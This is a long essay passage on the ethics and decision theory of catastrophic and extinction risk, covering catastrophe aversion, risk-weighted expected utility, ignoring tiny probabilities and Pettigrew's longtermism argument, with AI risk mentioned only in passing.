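### Does a death count for more when others die too?

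Large disasters can do harm that small ones don't. Stefánsson imagines a remote village that has two doctors and would struggle to replace them. Losing one would be a tragedy, but losing both would be a catastrophe for the village. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to a whole country. He compared the certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million, about two thirds of the US population when he wrote. Both have 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein thought losing 200 million people would do far more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200.

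Sunstein is probably right about a loss on that scale, since few of the country's institutions would survive it. But some of the additional harm would be further deaths, for example from hunger or untreated disease. If N already includes those deaths, raising it to a power above 1 partly counts them twice. The case for a power above 1 then has to rest on other harms, such as grief, lost knowledge and the breakdown of government.

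The main objection to any power other than 1 is that it makes the importance of one person's death depend on how many others die. With γ = 1.5, one more death in a disaster that has already killed nearly everyone adds about 134,000 times as much badness as a single isolated death. With γ = 0.5, it adds about 1/180,000 as much. Rheinberger and Treich find that the most common ways of adding up people's welfare are catastrophe neutral, meaning that the way deaths are grouped makes no difference. Standard cost-benefit analysis is also catastrophe neutral, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money. Under the alternatives that respond to grouping, a policy's evaluation can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect, which many scholars consider a flaw.

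Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), reject powers of N for a different reason. They argue that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on what people learn from it about future risks. An accident that kills few people can have immense consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious. They therefore recommend setting out each accident's likely consequences in detail rather than deriving them from the death toll.

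This objection is persuasive for accidents that leave a society able to react. If an AI system killed three people after escaping its developers' control, people would probably respond far more strongly than they would to a car crash with the same toll, and their response might prevent something worse. But no one would be left to learn from an extinction, so this effect makes some small disasters more important without adding to the importance of extinction.

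### The conflict with sharing risk equally

People often think it fairer to spread a risk evenly than to impose it all on a few. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with two doctors, Ann and Bob. Under the first option, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both options have one expected death. The second shares the risk equally but adds a 25% chance that both die.

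The same thing happens with any two independent risks p and q. The chance that both people die is pq, and the chance that neither does is 1 − p − q + pq. If the sum of p and q stays fixed, pq rises as the two risks become more equal. Two deaths and no deaths both become more likely, and a single death becomes less likely, which is the wider spread that a catastrophe-averse person dislikes.

Keeney's proof requires the risks to be independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and extend the analysis to linked risks. For example, if a coin toss decides which of the two doctors dies, both face a 50% risk but they never die together, so it is possible to equalize the risks and still avoid the worst outcome.

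The coin toss still leaves one doctor dead and the other alive. Someone who wants equal outcomes as well as equal risks might prefer a toss that kills both or neither. Rheinberger and Treich note that outcomes are most equal when everybody dies or nobody does. Applied to the whole world, this reasoning implies that a 10% chance of extinction is better than the certain death of 10% of humanity, although both have 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either give equality of outcomes little weight in such cases or think that extinction is bad for some further reason.

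### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments in which people made hypothetical decisions about risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 showed catastrophe acceptance, 3 showed aversion and 3 were mixed.

In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% chose to reduce large accidents. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar result among several hundred students. More than 70% preferred to reduce the frequency of accidents that killed one person rather than accidents that killed 300, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

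A desire for fairness explains some of the apparent acceptance. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to 50 of them would leave those 50 with a 5% risk and the other 50 with a 15% risk. Ten people would die on average under either plan, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Equal doses make the death toll only slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3.00 instead of 2.96. The participants were almost certainly responding to the unequal treatment, so their choice is very little evidence of their attitude to large disasters.

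Other results depended on how the researchers described the choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

There is also some direct evidence of catastrophe aversion. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports that a majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person to an independent risk for everyone in the group. The certain loss was chosen by 100 of the 118 participants when the group had 100 people. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risk.

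Attitudes also depend on the type of hazard. In a choice experiment about road accidents, Rheinberger estimated a γ of 0.84, which is mild catastrophe acceptance. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread a rare disaster they have little control over more than an everyday risk they can partly manage. An AI catastrophe, like a nuclear accident, would be rare and largely outside people's control, so attitudes to road safety may be a poor guide to how people would judge it.

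Even taken at face value, a γ of 0.84 would make little difference, lowering extinction's share in the three-disaster example from 94% to 85%. But the road experiment involved between one and six deaths a year, and applying its result to 8 billion deaths is a huge extrapolation. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the largest toll in any of them was 200 million, which is below the extreme tail.

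It is also unclear whether these choices should guide policy. People may find it hard to appreciate large numbers, so that 1,000 deaths don't feel ten times as bad as 100. Some of Rheinberger's participants said they would blame officials for a series of small accidents but regard a rare large one as bad luck. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it isn't a reason to think the victims of a large accident matter less.

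### Official safety limits

Some safety regulators are much more averse to catastrophes than most participants in these experiments. *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a report from Denmark's environment agency, describes the limit that European practice had converged on. An accident that kills one person should have a probability below 1 in 1,000 a year, and the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 each time the death toll rises by a factor of ten. The limit for an accident that kills 100 people is therefore 1 in 10 million a year. A limit that kept expected deaths constant would be 1 in 100,000.

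This limit corresponds to γ = 2. A power this high can make the worst outcomes dominate even when the tail exponent α is high. Under a hard ceiling, extinction's share of total badness is 1 − α/γ, provided γ is well above α. For terrorist attacks, with α = 1.4, extinction accounts for only 0.015% of expected deaths but would account for 30% of total badness if γ = 2.

Regulators designed such limits for industrial sites, and they become absurd when applied to extinction. They would cap the annual probability of 8 billion deaths at about 1 in 64 sextillion, and nobody could show that any technology meets that limit. Rheinberger and Treich also object that these limits lack a good theoretical basis.

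The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used a much smaller premium. When he estimated the value of preventing human extinction in 2100, he counted each of 12 billion lives as worth $28 million, a figure he deliberately set high to reflect the horror of extinction. That is 3.5 times the figure of about $8 million a life that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. For 12 billion deaths, a premium of that size corresponds to a γ of only about 1.05, which would raise extinction's share in the three-disaster example from 94% to 96%.

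### Is extinction a special case?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

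Counting deaths gives the answer Parfit expected from most people. In a world of 8 billion people, the difference between nobody dying and 99% dying is 7.92 billion deaths, while the difference between 99% and everyone dying is 80 million. Ordinary catastrophe aversion doesn't change which is greater. If badness is proportional to the death toll raised to the power γ, the second difference is greater only when 0.99^γ is less than one half, which requires a γ of about 69. Parfit's view therefore depends on a loss that begins only when nobody is left to rebuild, not on badness growing unusually fast with the death toll.

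Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference was greater. Separate groups answered different versions of the question, and the table gives the percentage in each group who thought the second difference was greater.

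| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

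Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate victims and neglected the long-term consequences. The higher figures for zebras and sterilisation support the claim about immediate victims, although the US result for sterilisation was not statistically significant. The reminder supports the claim about long-term consequences, since it gave participants no facts they couldn't have worked out themselves.

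The last row shows that most people would value a wonderful future if they were certain humanity would recover and enjoy it, but it doesn't show that they expect one. In a separate study of 183 Americans, also by Schubert and colleagues, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, assuming humanity survives. They were also nearly neutral on the claim that the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, which is one of the assumptions behind counting lost future lives as a harm.

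Schubert and colleagues also questioned people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the plain version of the question, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the second difference was greater. This helps explain why these respondents and much of the public disagree about priorities, but it doesn't show which group is right.

More recent surveys confirm that the public doesn't set priorities by multiplying probabilities by death tolls. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that about two thirds of American participants thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and about a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. In one of its surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths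 at today's population. Yet the median participant thought the chance had to reach 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. In another survey, participants ranked preventing extinction below improving health care, education, and law and order, and reducing poverty and homelessness.

To make the scale of extinction clearer, Coleman and colleagues then asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Next, they asked the same question about humanity. The median probability required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, but the participants gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other problems. Their priorities apparently didn't depend much on the probability they had just given.

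Expected deaths leave out future generations. If losing the future is as bad as F present deaths, the break-even probability of extinction falls from M/N to

M/(N + F)

where M is the expected deaths from all smaller disasters and N is the present population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate. If each of them counts as much as a present life, the break-even probability in the three-disaster example falls from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 20 billion.

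The narrow claim holds even with a much smaller F than that. In the version of the example where everyone dies with a probability of 0.02% and half of humanity dies with a probability of 0.08%, extinction contributed only about 30% of expected deaths. It would contribute more than half of the total loss if F were above 10.5 billion. F would reach that level if each of Bostrom's future lives counted as about a millionth of a present life.

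This strengthens the narrow claim if that claim is about total loss, but it doesn't change the distribution of expected deaths. It also assumes that half of humanity could die without ending the chance of a good future. If the survivors never recovered, that disaster would cause much of the same loss. Permanent disempowerment by AI might too, even if nobody died.

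## What do risk-averse rules recommend when most expected deaths lie in an unlikely outcome?

People can count every death equally and still be averse to risk. Two people who are risk-averse in the ordinary sense might accept every probability and death toll in the three-disaster example and still disagree about what to do. One mainly fears the worst outcome and wants to insure against it, so she has an extra reason to reduce the risk of extinction. The other has a reason to work on something else, because he mainly fears spending money or years of work on something that achieves nothing.

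Suppose one programme would cut the 0.1% chance of extinction to 0.099%, and a health programme with the same budget would save 10,000 people for certain. The first lowers the probability of 8 billion deaths by 1 in 100,000, so it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the health programme. Anyone who simply minimises expected deaths would therefore choose the first.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

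The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. One nature reserve guarantees 49 new species. Another offers 100 if the birds haven't migrated and none if they have, with a 50% chance of each. The second reserve has the higher expected number of new species, 50, but choosing the first seems sensible.

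Buchak's rule is called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pₖ)·(u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)), summed from k = 2 to n

The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and each has a value u(x). Pₖ is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xₖ. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in value from each step up to the next outcome, xₖ, weighted by r(Pₖ). The function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of doing better counts as 25%, so the birdwatcher's gamble is worth 25 species, far less than the safe reserve.

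For death tolls, the value of an outcome is minus the number of deaths, so badness still rises in proportion to the toll, unlike under catastrophe aversion. Only the weights on the probabilities change. In the three-disaster example, the chance of avoiding extinction is 99.9%, so extinction gets a weight of 1 − 0.999², or 0.1999%. The table gives the results for all the outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weighted deaths | Share of total |
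|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 44.9% | 20.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Small disaster | 50% | 69.9% | 699 | 0.004% |
| Large disaster | 5% | 9.7% | 974,000 | 5.7% |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 0.2% | 15,992,000 | 94.3% |

The weighted total is about 17 million deaths, twice the ordinary expectation, but extinction's share barely changes from 94.1%. The large disaster and extinction are both unlikely and among the worst outcomes, so the rule roughly doubles the weight of each. With r(p) = p^k, the rule multiplies each weight by about k.

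A more cautious person would get almost the same share. Buchak suggests it is just about reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. This corresponds to a k of about 2.6, at which extinction's share is still 94.3%.

The rule has a larger effect on the choice between the two programmes. With r(p) = p², cutting the extinction risk by one hundredth is worth about 160,000 lives, while the health programme is still worth about 10,000 because it works whatever else happens. The advantage of cutting extinction risk is now sixteen to one, up from eight to one. According to Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Buchak likewise argued in a 2019 lecture that we should spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people alive today, but put present health ahead of improving the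 chance of a wonderful long-term future.

Philosophers disagree about whether Buchak's rule is rational. One argument for it is that it can accommodate common preferences in the Allais paradox, which expected utility theory cannot easily do. People tend to choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

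One objection is that cautious choices can add up to a worse result. Suppose the birdwatcher must choose again the next day, between another guaranteed 49 species and a reserve that offers 100 only if the migration has started. Two safe choices give 98 species, but the two gambles would have given 100 for certain, because one of them had to succeed. Pettigrew answers that a birdwatcher who knew about both choices in advance would plan for them together and take both gambles. He adds that someone who didn't know would have no reason to regret the first choice, since new information can also lead people who maximize ordinary expected utility to similar losses.

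### Looking only at the worst case

As k increases, the rule gradually shifts all the weight to the worst outcome. At k = 100, extinction's share in the example is 98.8%. At k = 1,000, the rule treats a 0.1% chance of extinction as if it were 63%. In the limit, r(p) is zero for every probability below 1, so every improvement on the worst outcome drops out of the formula and only u(x₁) remains. The result is a pure worst-case rule, which ranks each option by its worst possible outcome.

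Under a worst-case rule, only extinction matters in the three-disaster example, but reducing its probability has no value. The first programme leaves a 0.099% chance that everyone dies, so its worst case is as bad as before. The same would be true if it cut the chance to one in a trillion. The health programme doesn't improve the worst case either, because the people it saves would die with everyone else. Since no policy can remove every possibility of extinction, the rule ranks all policies equally. It is useful only when some option eliminates the worst outcome.

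### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who call themselves risk-averse are worried that their own actions will achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two health charities, who thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the donor splits the money, the chance of achieving nothing may fall to 25%. A second donor believes that reducing the risk of extinction does more good in expectation, but gives to a health charity because money spent on reducing that risk would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

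Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. The difference an action makes is how much better the outcome is than if the person had done nothing. Someone with this attitude prefers a certain difference to an uncertain one with the same average.

We can apply the weighting p² to differences instead of outcomes. The extinction programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth

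(1/100,000)² × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8 lives

The health programme is certain to make its difference, so it is still worth the full 10,000. Risk aversion has taken the extinction programme from eight times the value of the health programme to 1/12,500 of it. Much milder risk aversion would also reverse the choice. With r(p) = p^k, the health programme is worth more whenever k is above about 1.18. A birdwatcher with k at about 1.18 would take 45 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100.

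Applying the function p² to the state of the world doubles the value of the extinction programme, while applying it to one's own contribution almost eliminates that value.

Aversion to unknown probabilities, which philosophers call ambiguity aversion, has a similar double effect. One way to model it is to average the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates, giving the pessimistic one more weight, say 80%. Suppose the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%. Expected deaths from extinction then range from 80,000 to 80 million, and the weighted average is 64 million, above the midpoint of 40 million. But if the extinction programme might save anywhere from zero to 160,000 lives in expectation, the same weighting lowers its value from the midpoint of 80,000 lives to 32,000.

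### Is it right to care about one's own difference?

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to go better. Suppose a coin toss will determine how many people survive a disaster. If a donor does nothing, 10 people survive on heads and none on tails. Option A saves 10 more people either way, so 20 survive on heads and 10 on tails. Option B saves 21 more people on tails but no more on heads, so 10 survive on heads and 21 on tails.

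Both options give a 50% chance that exactly 10 people survive. Otherwise, 20 survive under A and 21 under B, so B is better for the world. But a donor who weights differences by p² values A at 10 lives and B at only a quarter of 21, and so chooses A in order to be sure of having helped.

Their second argument concerns groups. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life lost. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and whenever one donor's risky project fails, the other's succeeds. Under the p² weighting, the safe project is worth 1.5 lives and the risky one is worth 1, so both donors choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

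The group argument is weaker in the three-disaster example. A hundred extinction programmes, each removing one hundredth of the original risk, would eliminate it and save 8 million lives in expectation, compared with 1 million for a hundred health programmes. But even if all hundred donors cared about the difference they made together, a p² weighting would value that difference at only 8,000 lives. Humanity had a 99.9% chance of avoiding extinction anyway, so the donors as a group would still probably make no difference.

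One defence of these rules is that people want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who saves hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant, but someone who spends a career trying to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the preference, but reply that people who hope to find meaning through benevolence can't coherently find it in a rule that conflicts with benevolence. This reply is effective against donors who say they only want to help others, but it doesn't refute someone who openly values personal achievement as well.

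Another argument for difference-making risk aversion is practical. Nobody can observe a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of extinction, so a donor could fund useless or harmful projects for decades without finding out. Preferring results that people can check protects against that. But the difficulty of checking is a reason to doubt the estimate of 80,000 lives, and a donor who has already lowered the estimate to account for that doubt should not discount for it again.

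*Better difference-making views* considers versions of the attitude that avoid some of these problems, for instance by not treating inaction as the default. Under most of them, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. They could also favour long shots more strongly than expected value does, so a concern with making a difference need not count against work on extinction.

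### Rethink Priorities' models

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities modelled how several kinds of risk aversion affect the value of donating to projects that reduce existential risk, compared with work on global health and animal welfare. In the more modest version, averting a catastrophe counted as preserving roughly 100 to 1,000 years of human life, so the results include benefits to future generations that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

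By plain expected value, a cautious existential-risk project scored about 630 per $1,000 donated, against about 20 for malaria nets. With moderate risk aversion under Buchak's rule, the project scored about 80 and the nets about 20. When the models applied the same kind of weighting to the difference the donor makes, the nets still scored about 16, but the project scored about −60, worse than doing nothing. Crediting the project with 10,000 to 100,000 years made all its scores larger but did not change their signs.

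A project can score below zero only if it might do harm, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology it was meant to make safer. Under plain expected value, the chance of success outweighs the chance of harm, but risk aversion about the difference one makes gives more weight to the harm and less to the success. The extinction programme in the example above could never backfire, so its value fell almost to zero but not below.

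The result also depends on what counts as making a difference. The negative scores come from assuming that a project achieves something only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In another model, reducing the probability of catastrophe counted as an achievement in itself, and the cautious project kept about half of its value even when the modellers gave much more weight to pessimistic estimates of its effect. A riskier project had a higher expected value before this weighting, about 1,600, but scored below zero after it.

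### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The main examples are the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximised expected winnings would give up everything they owned to play, and would almost certainly end up poor. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, a person who maximised expected winnings would hand over the wallet even if there were only a minute chance that the stranger was honest.

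The simplest version of the proposal treats every probability below a chosen threshold as zero and calculates the expectation as usual. In the three-disaster example, a threshold of 0.2% removes extinction. Expected deaths fall from 8.5 million to about 500,000, and the large disaster accounts for 99.9% of them. A threshold of 0.05% keeps extinction in the calculation, so expected deaths remain 8.5 million.

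The answer therefore depends entirely on where the threshold lies. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists this dependence among four key objections to the approach. If the threshold were exactly 0.1%, new evidence that lowered the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.0999% would remove 8 million expected deaths from the calculation.

The same work distinguishes objective chances, such as those in a lottery, from degrees of belief that reflect ignorance of how the world works. Probabilities of extinction from AI are mostly degrees of belief. A person might reasonably ignore some of them because they rest on so little evidence, but that reason is separate from their being small and could also apply to a badly supported estimate of 5%.

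*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) gives further objections, including that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the 0.1% chance of extinction consists of ten separate routes with a 0.01% chance each, every route falls below a threshold of 0.05% and we ignore extinction, although nothing about the world has changed. If we instead group extinction with the large disaster as "at least 10 million deaths", the combined probability is 5.1%, well above the threshold.

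Barrington adds that people who ignore improbable outcomes also ignore the differences between those outcomes. If they ignored any outcome with a probability below 0.2%, they would see no reason to reduce a 0.1% risk to one in a billion, or to prefer a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths to a 0.1% chance of 8 billion.

It also matters which probability we compare with the threshold. Greaves and colleagues point out that the tiny probability in a donor's decision is usually the chance that the donation makes a difference, not the chance of extinction. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the 0.1% chance of extinction would count, but the 1 in 100,000 chance that the programme prevents it would not. A hundred donors could then each ignore a project that would eliminate the risk if they all supported it.

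### In defence of expected value

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Arguments for this view usually start with a long shot that is clearly worth taking. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves 10 people in expectation.

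One of Wilkinson's arguments extends such judgements step by step. A version for death tolls starts with one certain death and assumes that a risk always gets worse if its probability halves and its death toll triples. A 50% chance of three deaths is then worse than one certain death, and a 25% chance of nine deaths is worse again. After 20 steps, the risk is about a one-in-a-million chance of 3.5 billion deaths, and the expected toll has risen from 1 to about 3,300. If each risk is worse than the one before, this last risk must be worse than one certain death.

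Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step. Someone who ignores probabilities below 0.1% rejects the tenth step, because they give full weight to a 1 in 512 chance of about 20,000 deaths and none to a 1 in 1,024 chance of about 59,000 deaths.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every view has an uncomfortable consequence. Reckless views let tiny chances of enormous payoffs outweigh everything else. Timid views rule out slightly riskier options, however much better the payoff. The remaining views give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas discuss versions of the problem for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

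Minimizing expected deaths avoids the most extreme form of recklessness because death tolls have a ceiling, unlike the payoffs in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. A one in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to less than one expected death, however terrible extinction would be. Someone who also counts future generations loses much of this protection.

Many published estimates of AI risk are too high for the dispute over ignoring small probabilities to matter. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, which are 38 and 300 times that threshold. Vasco Grilo's estimate of 0.004% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% by 2030 are both below it.

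However, the choice of period can reverse the result. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which Buffon would have ignored. The same risk can't be both important over a century and negligible in every year of it, so this is another reason to be wary of thresholds.

### When survival is the gamble

In the arguments so far, risk aversion about the state of the world has strengthened the case for preventing extinction. Pettigrew shows that it can weaken that case when we count the quality of future lives. His argument is aimed at longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-term future should be our most urgent priority. Longtermists usually support this view by calculating expected value.

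Pettigrew considers four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

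A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes each of the other three futures slightly more likely, in proportion to its existing probability. The extra chance of the long happy future adds about 1 billion units of value, and the extra chance of the long miserable one subtracts about 10 million. Expected value therefore strongly favours the donation.

Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5, the gain from the happy future shrinks to about 5 million units, because that future is the best outcome and very unlikely. The loss from the miserable future grows to about 15 million, because that future is the worst outcome. The middling future adds only about 1.5 million, so the donation does more harm than good. A person with this moderate aversion to risk would take 36 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100, and should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end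 to humanity.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. Suppose eight climbers are roped together, and three would rather turn back than risk serious injury for the summit. Pettigrew thinks a leader who can't consult them should turn back, even though the other five would go on. On this view, when a choice could harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse among them. Most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

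Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction and remains agnostic about what to conclude from the result. Many readers will think it shows that something is wrong with how longtermists value outcomes, or with the idea that morality consists in promoting the best ones.

The result holds for any initial probability of extinction. But with r(p) = p^1.5, it reverses if art, knowledge and similar achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses fairly easily if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future happens.

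### Replies to Pettigrew

Mogensen replies by questioning the step from one person's attitude to risk to a rule for everyone. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2022) imagines two people who both weight probabilities by p². Each can have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. The toss is worth a quarter of 11, or 2.75, to each person, so both would refuse it. But total welfare is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so a rule that applies risk aversion to the total, as Pettigrew's does, would recommend the toss.

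Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means evaluating each person's prospects first and then adding up the results. This can't be done for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they are never born. The principle therefore gives no guidance about extinction.

Pettigrew holds in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that rationality permits many attitudes to risk, from extreme aversion to extreme risk-seeking. In response to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that we don't have to justify a choice to the people it affects, only the attitude to risk we use to make it. Mogensen finds it hard to see why respect for others would require us to adopt their attitude to risk but let us override a choice they all agree on.

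Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, *The Monist*, 2024) think a simpler principle explains the climbers' case, namely that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk. Someone might have a child now who would grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child who would grow up adventurous. If the cautious child would have wanted the parent to wait, and the adventurous child would have wanted the parent to take the gamble of having a child now, either choice is wrong by the standards of the child it produces.

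Their most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. Lowering the chance of misery by a given amount does more good if it raises the chance of a happy or middling future than if it raises the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. People could instead work to prevent permanent totalitarianism or war. A peaceful, voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and the realistic ways to cause extinction, such as engineered weapons or reckless development of AI, could leave survivors in a much worse world. Advanced AI might also disempower humanity without killing everyone. This objection defeats the practical recommendation even if Pettigrew is right about risk aversion, but it doesn't settle whether extinction would be better than an unavoidable gamble on the future.

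Pettigrew's argument doesn't apply to a count of expected deaths, because it needs an outcome worse than extinction. That outcome is a long, miserable future, which risk aversion gives extra weight. When only the deaths of people now alive count, extinction is always the worst outcome, at 8 billion deaths, and a future in which everyone survives in misery adds none. A rule that gives more weight to worse outcomes can therefore only increase the weight on extinction.
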